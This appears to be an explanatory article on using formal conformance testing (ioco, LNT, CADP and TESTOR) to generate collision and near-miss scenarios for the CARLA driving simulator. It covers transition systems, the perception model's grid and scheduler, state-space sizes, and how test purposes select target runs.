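# Generating conformance test cases for autonomous-driving simulation from formal models and test purposes

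## What is conformance testing, and why use it to produce driving scenarios?

Conformance testing checks by experiment whether a system shows only the behaviour that a formal model of it allows. The tester sends inputs to the system and compares its outputs with the model, without looking at the system's code. Jéron and Morel, in *Test Generation Derived from Model-Checking*, gave it two aims, to detect errors and to increase confidence that an implementation is correct. Testers have traditionally applied it to communication protocols, where two machines must exchange the right messages in the right order. In 2022, researchers at Inria (the French national institute for computer science) and the University of Toronto used a conformance test generator to produce scenarios for a driving simulator. A scenario here is a simulator-ready description of a scene and of how the cars, cyclists and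 pedestrians in it move over time.

### Why dangerous situations end up in a simulator

An automated car has to cope with events that hardly ever happen, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind another vehicle just as the car arrives. Waiting for such events on public roads would take too long. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) puts the distance needed for solid statistical evidence of safe operation at billions of kilometres. Provoking the events deliberately on a road would endanger people. Testers therefore usually recreate them in a simulator such as CARLA, an open driving simulator, and observe how the sensors and driving software cope.

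Regulators now expect this kind of evidence. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must now support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and their virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29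 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by a seller of test tools, interprets the regulation as requiring manufacturers to find the scenarios and explain how they found them. It quotes a paragraph of the regulation on describing the "scenario identification and generation approach".

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) does prescribe a list of basic test scenarios for one narrow use, automated valet parking. In one, testers place the smallest road user that the system can detect on the car's path, behind a curve. In another, something crosses in front of the moving car with a high risk of collision. A list written by hand can be enough for a parking area where the car never exceeds 30 km/h, but city traffic needs far more scenarios.

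*Using Formal Conformance Testing to Generate Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Horel, Laugier and colleagues, 2022) identifies two techniques in common use. Constrained random generation chooses the details of a scene at random within set limits. It takes little effort, but many of the resulting scenarios are effectively the same, and because this repetition is hard to detect, a large number of runs may cover little. Manual writing lets an engineer target one feature of the driving system, but it is very slow and leaves gaps. At a crossing with one pedestrian and one other car, for example, the pedestrian may start before or after the other car has passed, may hesitate halfway, and may be hidden from the sensors for a moment or in full view throughout. Few engineers would write down all the combinations, and even fewer could show that their list was complete.

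### Deriving the scenario from a model

A third possibility is to describe once what can happen in a scene and have a program work out every way the event of interest can come about. Horel and colleagues choose a configuration, which is one map with its actors, their starting positions and the moves they may make. They write a formal model of it in LNT, a language in which concurrent processes synchronise on shared actions, and the verification toolbox CADP compiles the model into a graph of all the states the scene can reach. They add a test purpose, a small automaton that describes the situation to reach, such as a collision with a pedestrian. From the model and the test purpose, the tool TESTOR computes the part of the behaviour from which that situation can still come about, and a further step extracts a set of test cases from it. A translator turns each test case into a behaviour tree,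 made of sequential and parallel commands, which moves the actors in CARLA. People still have to write the model and set up the matching scene in the simulator, but the remaining steps are automatic.

Conformance testing can produce driving scenarios because a test generator and a scenario writer both have to work out how to bring about a given situation. The generator must bring the system into that situation before it can check how the system behaves there. It can do so only by sending inputs, so it has to compute a sequence of inputs that leads there. Horel and colleagues treat the CARLA simulator as the system under test, and the inputs in their model are the actors' moves. A sequence of inputs therefore records who moves where and in what order, which is most of what a scenario has to contain.

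Unlike random drawing, the method also guarantees that every generated test case aims at the chosen situation and that together the test cases cover all the variations in the model. This guarantee does not extend to behavior the model leaves out. If the model gives the pedestrian no way to turn back halfway, no scenario will show this, however many the tool generates.

The car industry uses the term "test case" differently. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025) is the British edition of the standard ISO 34505. According to its scope, engineers evaluate a scenario and then extend it to a test case, which needs a test objective, steps and expected results, among other things. The Inria and Toronto pipeline works in the opposite order, producing a test case first and then translating it into a scenario.

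### Transition systems, silence and conformance

The theory behind the generator is based on transition systems. A transition system is a graph of states joined by arrows, each labeled with an action. Formally, it is a tuple (Q, A, T, q₀), where Q is a set of states, A is a set of actions, T ⊆ Q × A × Q is the set of transitions, and q₀ is the initial state. A transition (q, a, q′) means that the system can move from state q to state q′ by performing action a.

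Testing requires knowing who controls each action. The tester controls the inputs, while the system controls the outputs, which the tester can only observe. Internal actions, written τ, are invisible from outside. A trace is a sequence of visible actions that the system can perform from its starting state, and traces are all the tester can observe.

*Specification-based test generation with TGV* (Calamé, 2005) distinguishes three ways a system can stop producing output. It may be waiting for an input, in a deadlock (a state that no transition leaves), or in a livelock (an endless loop of internal actions). All three are called quiescence, which the theory treats as an observable event by representing it as a special output, δ. Adding a loop labelled δ to every quiescent state of a transition system M gives its suspension automaton, Δ(M). A real tester cannot wait forever to confirm quiescence,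 so it sets a timer. If the timer is too short, the tester will mistake a slow system for a quiescent one.

A model is a mathematical object, so it cannot be compared directly with a piece of software or a machine whose inner workings the tester does not know. Under the testing hypothesis, testers therefore assume that some transition system also describes the real system's behaviour, even though nobody can write it down. They also assume that the system never refuses an input. Both assumptions are open to question. For example, a driving simulator moves its cars along continuous paths, so a description by separate states and actions can fit it only at the level of the events that the tester records, such as a collision.

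With these pieces in place, conformance has an exact definition, input-output conformance or ioco for short. A system conforms to a model if, after any sequence of actions that the model allows, the system produces only outputs, or silence, that the model also allows at that point. Write S for the system, M for the model, and out(X after σ) for everything that X may show next, silence included, once it has performed the trace σ. Then:

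S ioco M  ⇔  for every trace σ of Δ(M):  out(Δ(S) after σ) ⊆ out(Δ(M) after σ)

The sign ⊆ means "is a subset of", which makes the relation more permissive than equality. Where the model allows several outputs, the system may always produce the same one. The condition also covers only the model's traces, so if the system receives an input at a point where the model has no transition for it, the system may behave in any way from then on.

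### A braking example

For example, the system under test might be a small emergency-braking controller. Its model has one input, "obstacle", and two outputs, "warn" and "brake". The controller produces no output until it receives "obstacle". It may then brake at once or warn the driver first, but after a warning it must brake. The run ends after it brakes.

Two manufacturers each build a controller. Controller A always brakes immediately and has no warning function. Controller B always warns, and then, through a programming error, does nothing. Both ignore any further "obstacle" signals. The table lists what each can show after each trace of the model. (Waiting in silence for a while changes nothing here, so the table leaves out traces that differ only in that.)

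| After the trace | Model | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | silence | silence | silence |
| obstacle | brake or warn | brake | warn |
| obstacle, warn | brake | (cannot occur) | silence |
| obstacle, brake | silence | silence | (cannot occur) |

Controller A conforms because its entry in every row is a subset of the model's entry. Where a trace cannot occur, its entry is the empty set, which is a subset of every set. Controller B does not conform because it can stay silent after a warning, when the model allows only braking. A controller that brakes on an empty road would violate the first row.

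Controller B also shows why the theory treats silence as an output. An older and weaker relation, ioconf, compares only real outputs. Controller B produces no real output after its warning, and the empty set is a subset of {brake}, so ioconf would count the controller as correct even though it fails to brake.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

A test case run against a system ends in one of three verdicts, which Marsso, Mateescu and Serwe (2018) define in *TESTOR* using both the model and the test purpose. Suppose the test purpose for the braking controller is to observe a warning followed by braking. The tester sends "obstacle" and waits. If it observes a warning and then braking, the verdict is pass, because the controller has behaved correctly and fulfilled the test purpose. If silence follows the warning, the verdict is fail, because the model does not allow silence at that point.

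Controller A brakes at once, and the verdict is inconclusive. The controller has done nothing wrong, but a warning can no longer follow, so this run cannot fulfil the purpose. Jéron and Morel allow the inconclusive verdict only when a pass has become impossible. They also want test cases to minimise these verdicts by adapting to what the system does, because testers learn little about the system from a test suite full of inconclusive runs.

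A fail verdict is stronger evidence than a pass. The test cases are constructed so that a correct system cannot fail, as long as the assumptions about the system hold. A pass covers only one run, and a system that is free to choose between several outputs may behave correctly in that run and incorrectly in the next. In theory, a test suite can detect every system that does not conform, but Jéron and Morel make this claim under assumptions about the implementation, and in practice testers stop after finitely many runs.

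If the test purpose is a collision with a pedestrian, the test passes when the simulated car hits the pedestrian. A pass confirms that the simulator reached the planned situation and doesn't measure how well the car drove.

### From protocols to cars

The theory goes back to Jan Tretmans. His *Conformance testing with labelled transition systems* (1996) presented two algorithms for generating tests, each with its own definition of a correct implementation. The first assumes that a system and its environment take part in each interaction on equal terms, as most earlier testing theory did. The second separates inputs from outputs, and ioco belongs to that line of work.

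Meanwhile, French researchers were building a tool called TGV ("Test Generation with Verification technology"). They developed the first prototype under a contract with the French defence procurement agency, which ran from November 1994 to November 1995 and was meant to find out whether automatic test generation was feasible and worth its cost in industry. Three tools had to generate tests for the same protocol, DREX, from the same specification and from test purposes written in ordinary language. Verimag, one of the laboratories involved, also lists later projects on its page *TGV*, including an embedded system for the European Space Agency and a protocol that keeps memory caches consistent, for the computer maker Bull. TGV's makers called their theory "inspired" by ioco. Calamé compared the definitions used in the two theories in 2005 and concluded that they correspond.

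TESTOR followed in 2018. Marsso and two colleagues kept TGV's approach but rebuilt the tool from modular components on top of CADP. They extended its algorithms so that it can construct a test case while running the test against the system, and they made test purposes easier to write. They tried TESTOR on three published case studies and on more than 10,000 examples from CADP's regression tests. All three researchers also co-wrote the 2022 driving paper, with five others. For that paper, the group modelled street scenes in LNT, wrote a translator from test cases to behaviour trees, and reused the generator from the earlier work.

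## How are a vehicle and its surroundings written as a formal model?

A formal model of a traffic scene is a program that lists the actors, gives each one rules for moving, and leaves open whatever may vary, such as whether a pedestrian pauses before the next step. *Formally Modeling Autonomous Vehicles in LNT for Simulation and Testing* (Marsso, Mateescu and colleagues, 2022) presents two such programs. One describes how a car plans and follows its route, and the other describes what its sensors perceive. The scenarios for the CARLA simulator came from the second program.

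Both programs consist of processes that run in parallel, keep their own variables and communicate through gates. When several processes share a gate, they must all be ready before an action on it can happen. They then perform the action together, in a single step called a rendezvous, which can also pass data between them. For instance, if an obstacle and the map share a gate for position reports, the obstacle cannot move without the map recording it. Where a process can continue in several ways, the operator "select" lists the alternatives, and CADP's compiler follows every one. In the resulting transition system, each rendezvous is a labelled transition, and each state records the point each process has reached and the values of its variables.

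### A street map for route planning

The control model came first. It is a translation of an earlier model in another language, and it splits the car into four processes:

- The GPS process stores the street that the car is on.
- The radar process keeps a list of nearby streets with obstacles in them, and passes the list on only when it has changed.
- The decision process computes a route to the destination.
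- The action process drives the route.

To get a route, the action process sends the decision process the list of streets to avoid. The decision process requests the car's position from the GPS process. If the car is already at its destination, the decision process performs the action ARRIVAL and the run ends. Otherwise it searches the map and sends back a list of turns, which the action process starts to carry out. Whenever the radar reports a change, the action process requests a new route. If obstacles block every route, the decision process sends back an empty list of turns and the car waits for the obstacles to move.

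The map is a directed graph whose nodes are crossroads and whose edges are streets, so a two-way street needs two edges. An actor always fills a whole street, but the modeller can split a long street into several edges. Each obstacle has a list of moves. In each move, it turns at the next crossroads, leaves the map, or does one of the two at random. In the published example, the obstacles are a baby called Lily and a cyclist called Theo, with one random move each. An obstacle waits if the next street is occupied. A collision occurs when the car enters a street that contains an obstacle.

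This can happen even though the car plans a route around obstacles. The action process may make the car's next turn before it receives the radar's latest list, so the car may drive into a street that Theo has only just entered. The programmers noted in a comment at this point in the code that new radar data ought to take priority over the next move.

For a map of 22 streets with these two obstacles, CADP generated a transition system of 59,781 states and 179,884 transitions in about a minute on a laptop. CADP then merged states from which the same actions were possible and led to equivalent states (strong bisimulation minimisation), leaving 13,305 states and 28,601 transitions.

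### Why perception needed a second model

A graph of streets is enough to test whether a car finds a way around an obstruction, but it is too coarse for testing a sensor. Its streets have no angles or lengths and its obstacles have no size or speed, so the model cannot represent a parked van hiding a child. The route planning also adds many states that don't affect a test of the sensor alone.

Marsso and colleagues therefore kept the overall structure, replaced the graph with a grid, and removed every component of the car except its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In this perception model, the ego vehicle (the automated car at the centre of a scenario) follows a list of moves that the modeller wrote in advance, instead of planning its own. They argue that a precomputed or random trajectory is good enough for testing perception, but they plan to unify the two models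 so that they can also test the car's control on a precise map. Until then, a collision in the perception model results from the lists of moves, not from a mistake by driving software.

### The grid and the actors on it

The perception model divides the scene into a grid of cells, ten by ten by default. Each cell is free, contains the car, or contains an obstacle. A cell with an obstacle also records the obstacle's name, the rectangle it covers, its speed and direction, and whether the car's sensors can see past it. Buildings are obstacles with speed zero. A process called the map manager keeps the master copy of the grid and sends it to the other processes after every change.

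Each moving obstacle is a separate process with its own list of moves. A move can go in one of eight directions, or be "none" or "random". The speed, from zero to three, is the number of cells that an obstacle crosses in one straight move, while a diagonal move always crosses one cell. A move proceeds as follows:

1. The obstacle receives the current grid from the map manager.
2. It advances cell by cell in the direction of its next move, and stops early if the next cell is occupied.
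3. It reports its old and new positions to the map manager.
4. The map manager clears the old cells, fills the new ones and sends out the updated grid.

An obstacle may also wait before making its next move, so a fixed list of moves determines its path but not its timing. At the end of the list, the obstacle performs the action END_OBSTACLE and stands still, unless the modeller has set it to repeat the list.

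A random move also leaves the obstacle's path undetermined. The obstacle can go up, down, left or right, or stay still, and the compiler follows all five possibilities, so the model describes a family of scenarios. PRISSMA's *Tests and audit requirements*, one of several reports from a French project on validating automated vehicles, describes the LNT model as more abstract than a "logical scenario", the usual term for a description that gives each element a range of values, such as the possible widths of a lane. The reason given in the report is that the actors' behaviour remains unknown until the tool has derived concrete scenarios.

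The car follows nearly the same rules as the obstacles, but it may enter an occupied cell. When it does, the map manager performs the action COLLISION, which includes the obstacle's name, and the run stops. If the car reaches the end of its list first, it performs ARRIVAL and the run stops.

Marsso and colleagues bar obstacles from occupied cells so that the scenarios stay relevant to the car under study, the ego vehicle. Otherwise, many runs might end with a cyclist riding into a wall. The rule also means that collisions in the model happen only when the ego vehicle drives into something, so a lorry cannot hit it from behind. In one of the configurations that Horel and colleagues tried, the ego vehicle stands still in the middle of a crossroads while three obstacles move around it, so no collision can occur under these rules.

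To model a new scene, an engineer writes only the initial grid, the obstacles and the lists of moves. These took between 96 and 121 lines of LNT in each of the ten configurations of Horel and colleagues, which shared another 1,130 lines. Marsso, Mateescu and colleagues (2022) released both models for download in *AutoVehicles* under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence.

### Ticks

In LNT, actions happen one at a time. Two actors never move at the same moment, however the processes are arranged. When the researchers first played their scenarios in CARLA, the actors moved in separate jerks instead of continuously. They responded by adding a process called the scheduler, which divides a run into rounds. In each round every actor makes one move (or stays put), in a fixed order, and then the scheduler emits the action TICK:

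pedestrian moves → other car moves → ego vehicle moves → TICK → next round

The simulator can later execute everything between two ticks in parallel. The ego vehicle moves last in each round so that the obstacles have finished their moves before a collision or an arrival immediately ends the run.

The example configuration printed with the model, a crossroads with buildings at the corners, shows how the rounds work. Columns are numbered from the left and rows from the top, both starting at zero. The ego vehicle starts in column 6, row 9, and drives up the grid at two cells per move, behind another car. A pedestrian starts in column 2, row 3, and walks to the right at one cell per move, through the gap between the two cars. Suppose the ego vehicle stands still in the first round and nobody else pauses.

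| After round | Pedestrian (column, row) | Ego vehicle (column, row) |
|---|---|---|
| start | 2, 3 | 6, 9 |
| 1 | 3, 3 | 6, 9 |
| 2 | 4, 3 | 6, 7 |
| 3 | 5, 3 | 6, 5 |
| 4 | 6, 3 | 6, 3: COLLISION |

If the pedestrian pauses once on the way, the car reaches row 3 first. The pedestrian, now in column 5, cannot enter the occupied cell, and the car continues without a collision. The compiler finds both runs and all the others that differ in when the pedestrian pauses.

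The fixed order also makes the transition system smaller. Three actors can take their turns in six orders, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 sequences over four rounds. The sequences that the scheduler removes can lead to different outcomes, although Marsso and colleagues describe them as equivalent. In round 4 of the example, the pedestrian steps into the cell and the car then hits them. If the car moved first, it would already occupy the cell when the pedestrian's turn came, and there would be no collision. The model still includes this outcome because the pedestrian can pause, but a modeller who removed the pauses would lose it.

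### Keeping random moves near the car

A pedestrian who moves at random in a far corner of the map adds thousands of states to the model without ever coming near the car. Another process, RESTRAND (short for "restraining random"), therefore uses the position reports to restrict random moves. An obstacle can make any random move within a square around the car, which extends two cells in each direction in the example. Outside the square, it can only move towards the car, along the axis on which the two are farther apart. Moves that the modeller has written out explicitly are exempt.

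Making distant pedestrians with random moves all head for the car reduces the number of states and produces more encounters within range of the LiDAR. It also biases the set of scenarios. This bias is intended in tests meant to provoke close encounters, but it means that the frequency of an event among the scenarios can't be used to estimate its frequency in traffic.

### What the car perceives

The LiDAR process computes the perception grid, a five-by-five square of cells with the car at its centre, so the car perceives two cells in every direction. Each cell has one of seven codes.

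| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | the car itself |
| F | free |
| O | an opaque obstacle |
| M | an opaque obstacle in a cell that was free in the previous grid |
| T | a transparent obstacle |
| N | a transparent obstacle in a cell that was free in the previous grid |
| U | unknown: off the map, or hidden behind an opaque obstacle |

An obstacle is "transparent" if the sensor can detect what lies behind it. Pedestrians and poles are transparent, while cars and buildings are opaque. Horel and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a ball and a truck.

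After each move of the car, the process copies the relevant part of the map and converts its contents into these codes. It then looks for opaque obstacles in the eight cells that touch the car. Each opaque obstacle hides three cells in the outer ring, which become U. For example, a van directly in front of the car hides the cell behind it and one cell on each side of that cell. A child standing in any of these three cells would be on the map but missing from the perception grid. A pedestrian in the van's place would leave all three cells visible.

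Finally, the process compares the new grid with the previous one and changes O to M, or T to N, wherever a cell was free before. It compares cells by their position relative to the car, so a building that the car approaches also gets an M, although it has not moved.

Horel and colleagues describe this grid as the ideal output of a perception algorithm that receives the car's LiDAR data. It has no noise, false detections or missed objects.

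### Checking the model before use

An error in the model can affect every scenario that the generator derives from it. The researchers therefore stepped through the models by hand in CADP's interactive simulator and then used a model checker, a program that searches a transition system for any run that violates a stated property. They wrote the properties in MCL, a logic for describing sequences of actions and the data in them.

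One property of the control model concerns the car's position, which must be right after every move. In simplified notation, with * for "any number of times", it is:

[ any\* · UPDATE_POSITION(s) · other\* · CAR_MOVE(m) · other\* · UPDATE_POSITION(s′) where s′ does not follow from s and m ] false

Here s and s′ are streets, m is a move, and "other" is any action except a car move or a position update. The brackets enclose a pattern, and "false" after them means that no run may match it. In the forbidden pattern, the car reports that it is in street s, makes the move m, and then reports a street s′ that it could not have reached from s by that move. This is a safety property, meaning that it forbids something bad.

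A second property states that every run ends. Sooner or later the car must arrive, a collision must occur, or the obstacles must finish their moves. If TERMINATE represents these three actions, the formula is:

not ⟨ not TERMINATE ⟩ @

The sign @ means infinite repetition, so the formula excludes any infinite run in which no terminal action happens. It does not exclude a run that deadlocks, because that run is finite. Marsso and colleagues point out that the formula expresses the intended property only if the model has no deadlocks, which is easy to check separately. For the perception model, Horel and colleagues verified a stricter version, in which each run must eventually end in a collision or an arrival, and it is not enough for the obstacles to finish.

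A model checker examines every run, but only for the properties it is given. The code in Marsso and colleagues' appendix appears to contain two slips, both to do with moving down the grid. Before an obstacle moves down, the code checks the row above it instead of the row below. The rule that steers distant obstacles towards the car also compares the horizontal distance in one place where it should compare the vertical distance. Neither slip affects the printed example, in which nothing moves down, and the version used in the experiments may not have contained them. Checking the termination property would be a poor way to find the first slip, because that property does not concern which cells the obstacles enter. A property forbidding obstacles to enter occupied cells would target it directly.

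### How large the models become

The size of the transition system varies enormously with the configuration and is known only after CADP has generated the system. Horel and colleagues measured ten configurations of the perception model on a server with 384 GB of memory, and the table shows seven of them. The state and transition counts are from after minimisation, and the time covers both generation and minimisation.

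| Configuration | Moving obstacles | States | Transitions | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-crossing | 1 | 258 | 449 | 10 s | 651 MB |
| Highway | 2 | 1,277 | 2,431 | 13 s | 599 MB |
| Crossroads, fixed paths | 2 | 4,860 | 9,403 | 24 s | 744 MB |
| Near miss | 3 | 18,359 | 38,753 | 252 s | 842 MB |
| Crossroads, random moves | 2 | 111,401 | 226,558 | 1,408 s | 3,741 MB |
| Same, with a longer car journey | 2 | 144,045 | 296,559 | 1,761 s | 4,490 MB |
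| Immobile car | 3 | 345,166 | 707,363 | 7,497 s | 14,831 MB |

The three configurations missing from the table are variants of the crossroads with fixed paths, with 1,848 to 3,232 states each. At the other end of the range, the configuration with the immobile car needed just over two hours and nearly 15 GB of memory.

The number of states grows mainly because the actors' possibilities multiply. An obstacle with six moves in its list can have completed between zero and six of them, which gives seven possibilities. Two such obstacles have up to 7 × 7 = 49 combinations and three have up to 343, not counting the car's own position. Longer lists also increase the number of states. The obstacles in the near-miss configuration have 12 moves in total, and those around the immobile car have 23. The second configuration has almost 19 times as many states, although its layout is also different.

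Random moves add even more states. An obstacle on a fixed path has only one possible position after a given number of moves, but one that moves at random could be in many different cells, and each cell needs its own states. When Horel and colleagues let the pedestrian and the other car move at random, the crossroads model grew about 23-fold, from 4,860 to 111,401 states. The run stops when the car arrives, so a longer journey gives the obstacles more time to move, but lengthening it from 7 moves to 11 added only another 29 per cent.

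The scheduler and RESTRAND both reduce the model's size by removing states. Modellers can also reduce it by switching off the perception grid computation in the LiDAR process when a check does not need it. Smaller grid cells make the map more precise but require more computing.

*AutonomousCar* (Muller and Garavel, 2022) greatly increased the number of obstacles and turned the car model into a benchmark for the Model Checking Contest, a yearly competition between verification tools. The 2026 contest tested tools with questions about 147 models, allowing 16 GB of memory and 30 or 60 minutes per run (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026, *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026*).

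The contest uses Petri nets, in which tokens move between places. Each arrangement of tokens, called a marking, corresponds to a state. Muller and Garavel automatically translated the LNT model into Petri nets for one to ten moving obstacles and removed all the data. They published two versions of each net, one from before the compiler's optimisations and one from after.

| Moving obstacles | Places in the optimised net | Reachable markings, optimised | Reachable markings, not optimised |
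|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 227 | 117,338 |
| 2 | 33 | 2,314 | 4.05 million |
| 3 | 41 | 22,521 | 144 million |
| 5 | 57 | 1.80 million | 158 billion |
| 10 | 97 | 60.7 billion | 3.24 × 10¹⁸ |

Each additional obstacle adds only eight places to the optimised net, but it multiplies the number of markings by about ten at first and by nearly eight at the end. The optimisations reduce the number of markings by a factor of about 1,750 with two obstacles and more than 50 million with ten.

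These numbers are not predictions for the full model, because removing the data has two opposite effects on the count. The net no longer records which cell an obstacle is in, so it merges situations that the LNT model keeps apart, which lowers the count. It also cannot check whether a cell is free, so it permits moves that the LNT model forbids, which raises the count. Both the full model and the nets grow steeply with each added actor. None of the ten configurations that Horel and colleagues used to generate scenarios has more than three moving obstacles, far fewer than a busy city junction has.

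## How does a test purpose describe a collision or another target situation?

A formal model of a street scene contains every run its rules allow, including many in which the car simply reaches its destination. The test purpose is an automaton that selects the runs a tester wants, and its current state records how far a run has progressed towards the target situation. For a collision with a pedestrian, the automaton needs only two states, one for before the collision and one for after it.

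### The definition

Formally, a test purpose is a transition system (Q, A, T, q₀) with the same set of actions A as the model and two sets of marked states, Accept and Refuse. Marsso and colleagues took over three requirements from the older tool TGV when they built TESTOR:

- The automaton is deterministic, so no state has two transitions with the same action.
- It is complete, so every state has a transition for every action.
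- The accepting and refusing states are traps, which a run cannot leave once it has entered them.

For every state q and action a, there is therefore exactly one state q′ with (q, a, q′) ∈ T. Calamé adds that no state may be both accepting and refusing, and that the test purpose must have a path from its initial state to an accepting state. Refusing states are optional.

A test passes if it reaches an accepting state and is inconclusive if it reaches a refusing state, beyond which the generator does not search. Only the model determines what counts as a failure. Calamé describes refused sequences as behaviour that the system "shall not show", but his table of verdicts lists a refused sequence as inconclusive if the model allows it.

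Completeness prevents correct systems from receiving a fail verdict. The generator traverses the model and the purpose together, so an action with no transition in the purpose would also be missing from the combined graph. In the braking example, controller A brakes without the warning specified in the purpose. If the purpose had no transition for "brake" at that point, the generator would treat braking as a forbidden output, and controller A would fail instead of receiving an inconclusive verdict.

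A complete automaton for the driving model would be too large to write out by hand, because each LiDAR report contains a whole perception grid and a whole map, and every combination is a different action. TESTOR therefore lets a transition labelled * stand for every action that has no other transition from the same state. (In the formulas of the previous section, the asterisk meant repetition.) If a state still lacks transitions for some actions, TESTOR adds a * transition from the state to itself, so an action that the test purpose doesn't mention doesn't change its state.

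Because of these self-loops, a purpose that lists only "A, then B" accepts any run in which B happens after A, whatever else happens before or between them. A tester who wants at least one tick between A and B has to write "A, then TICK, then B".

### A collision with a pedestrian

Horel and colleagues draw this purpose as an automaton with two states. With the loop that the tool adds, its transitions are:

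```
state 0:   COLLISION !PEDESTRIAN   → state 1 (accepting)
state 0:   *                       → state 0 (added by the tool)
```

The exclamation mark introduces the data that come with an action, here the name of the obstacle. Marsso and colleagues give the same purpose as an LNT process:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `process PURPOSE [TESTOR_ACCEPT: none, COLLISION: COLLISION_O] is` | The process uses two gates. A collision comes with an obstacle's name, and the acceptance marker comes with no data. |
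| `COLLISION (Pedestrian);` | The first listed action is a collision with the pedestrian. |
| `loop TESTOR_ACCEPT end loop` | The marker repeats forever, which identifies the state as accepting. |
| `end process` | The description ends. |

The loop on state 0 covers every move, tick and sensor report before the collision. It also covers an arrival and a collision with anything else. After either of these, the model has stopped with the purpose still in state 0, so the run can never reach state 1 and the purpose needs no refusing state.

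The name in the purpose refers to one specific actor. The model has separate names for a second pedestrian ("PedestrianB") and for buildings ("Scenery"), so hitting either would not fulfil this purpose.

### The other purposes for driving

Horel and colleagues used four purposes, in fourteen combinations with their ten configurations.

| Purpose | What the run must contain | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
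| Collision with the pedestrian | COLLISION with the pedestrian's name | The four crossroads with fixed paths; the crossroads with random moves and a longer car journey |
| Collision with the other car | COLLISION with the other car's name | T-crossing; highway; the crossroads with random moves and a longer car journey |
| Arrival | ARRIVAL | T-crossing; highway; near miss |
| LiDAR | A perception grid with an obstacle right next to the car | Near miss; immobile car; the crossroads with random moves and the shorter car journey |

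The arrival purpose is meant to select journeys without a collision. It does not have to mention collisions, because the model stops at the first collision or arrival, so no run can contain both. If a later version of the model let the car continue after a light impact, the purpose would also accept journeys with collisions unless it had a transition from COLLISION to a refusing state.

The LiDAR purpose depends on the contents of the perception grid, so the modeller must leave the grid computation on. With it off, the published model marks every cell as free, and no run can fulfil the purpose. Of the four purposes, this one comes closest to describing a near miss, but a pedestrian walking past a stationary car also fulfils it.

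When the pedestrian follows a fixed path, the test purpose determines only the timing of the pedestrian's moves and pauses. In the configurations with random moves, where the pedestrian can move in any direction, it also determines which paths appear in the tests, because only some paths lead to the target situation.

### What a refusing state does

As an illustration of a richer purpose, suppose a tester wants the LiDAR to perceive the pedestrian before the car hits them, and does not want the car to hit the other car first. In the printed crossroads configuration, the pedestrian is the only transparent obstacle, so a code T or N anywhere in the perception grid means that the LiDAR perceives the pedestrian. The purpose needs four states:

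| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | LiDAR report with a T or N in the grid | seen |
| start | any collision | refuse |
| seen | collision with the pedestrian | accept |
| seen | any other collision | refuse |
| start or seen | anything else | unchanged |

The collision run in the previous section fulfils this purpose. After round 3, the ego vehicle is in column 6, row 5, and the pedestrian is in column 5, row 3. The pedestrian is within the LiDAR's range, so the purpose moves to "seen". In round 4, the ego vehicle hits the pedestrian and the purpose moves to "accept".

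Now suppose a van is parked in column 5, row 4. It blocks neither the pedestrian's path nor the car's, but after round 3 it is diagonally in front of the car and hides the pedestrian's cell. The pedestrian was out of range in the earlier rounds, so the test purpose is still in "start" when the car hits the pedestrian, and the purpose moves to "refuse".

The refusing state does not affect the selection here. The model stops after any collision, so the run could not have reached "accept" even if the purpose had stayed in "start". A refusing state affects the selection only if the run could otherwise continue to an accepting state.

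A test purpose needs a refusal if the tester wants a collision with a pedestrian whom the LiDAR never perceived. A collision with the pedestrian leads from "start" to "accept", and a report that shows the pedestrian, as a T or N in the grid, leads from "start" to "refuse". Of the two runs, only the one with the van fulfils this purpose. Without the refusal, the added self-loop would absorb such a report, and the purpose would accept every collision with the pedestrian.

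### Unwanted detours

The self-loops suit a purpose such as "collision with a pedestrian", where any sequence leading to the collision is acceptable, but they cause problems when a tester wants one exact sequence. Marsso and colleagues demonstrate this with a circuit for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an older cipher. The circuit's three inputs are KEY, DATA, and CRYPT, which is true for encryption and false for decryption. It processes the data in sixteen rounds, each with its own subkey, and returns the result on OUTPUT.

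Their first purpose, PURPOSE1, lists four actions for encrypting one block of data:

CRYPT (true) → KEY → DATA → OUTPUT → accept

The test purpose produces a much more complicated test case than intended, although it appears to describe a single short test. Its initial state specifies only CRYPT (true), so the tool adds a loop for everything else. The tester may then send CRYPT (false) before CRYPT (true).

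PURPOSE2 rules out these detours by sending every unlisted action to a refusing state, so it must also list every harmless action. For example, subkeys are visible actions in the circuit's model, so PURPOSE2 has to permit them explicitly while it waits for the data and the output. PURPOSE2 is 25 lines of LNT, compared with seven for PURPOSE1.

A driving purpose that prescribed the pedestrian's exact steps would likewise have to allow some unlisted actions. If it refused them all, it would refuse ticks, LiDAR reports and the other actors' moves, and the scenario could not get past its first round.

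A third approach runs the purpose in parallel with the model as an ordinary LNT process. The two must perform every action on the shared gates together, so an input that the purpose does not offer cannot happen, and the tool adds no loops. The purpose need not mention the subkeys, because they are not on a shared gate. PURPOSE1 would work as intended here. Marsso and colleagues also present a more general purpose, PURPOSE3, which stores whatever key and data arrive and calculates the correct output from them, so it covers decryption as well as encryption.

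The choice of purpose also greatly affects computing time. The table gives TESTOR's times for a simplified version of the circuit. The complete test graph is the part of the model's observable behaviour from which the purpose can still be fulfilled, with verdicts added.

| Purpose | One test case | Complete test graph |
|---|---|---|
| PURPOSE1, with added loops | 6.1 hours | more than a week |
| PURPOSE2, with written refusals | 7.6 hours | 27 seconds |
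| PURPOSE3, in parallel with the model | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |

The refusals make the complete graph manageable, but they do not speed up the search for a single test case. Marsso and colleagues attribute PURPOSE3's speed to the LNT compiler, which can optimise the model and the purpose together.

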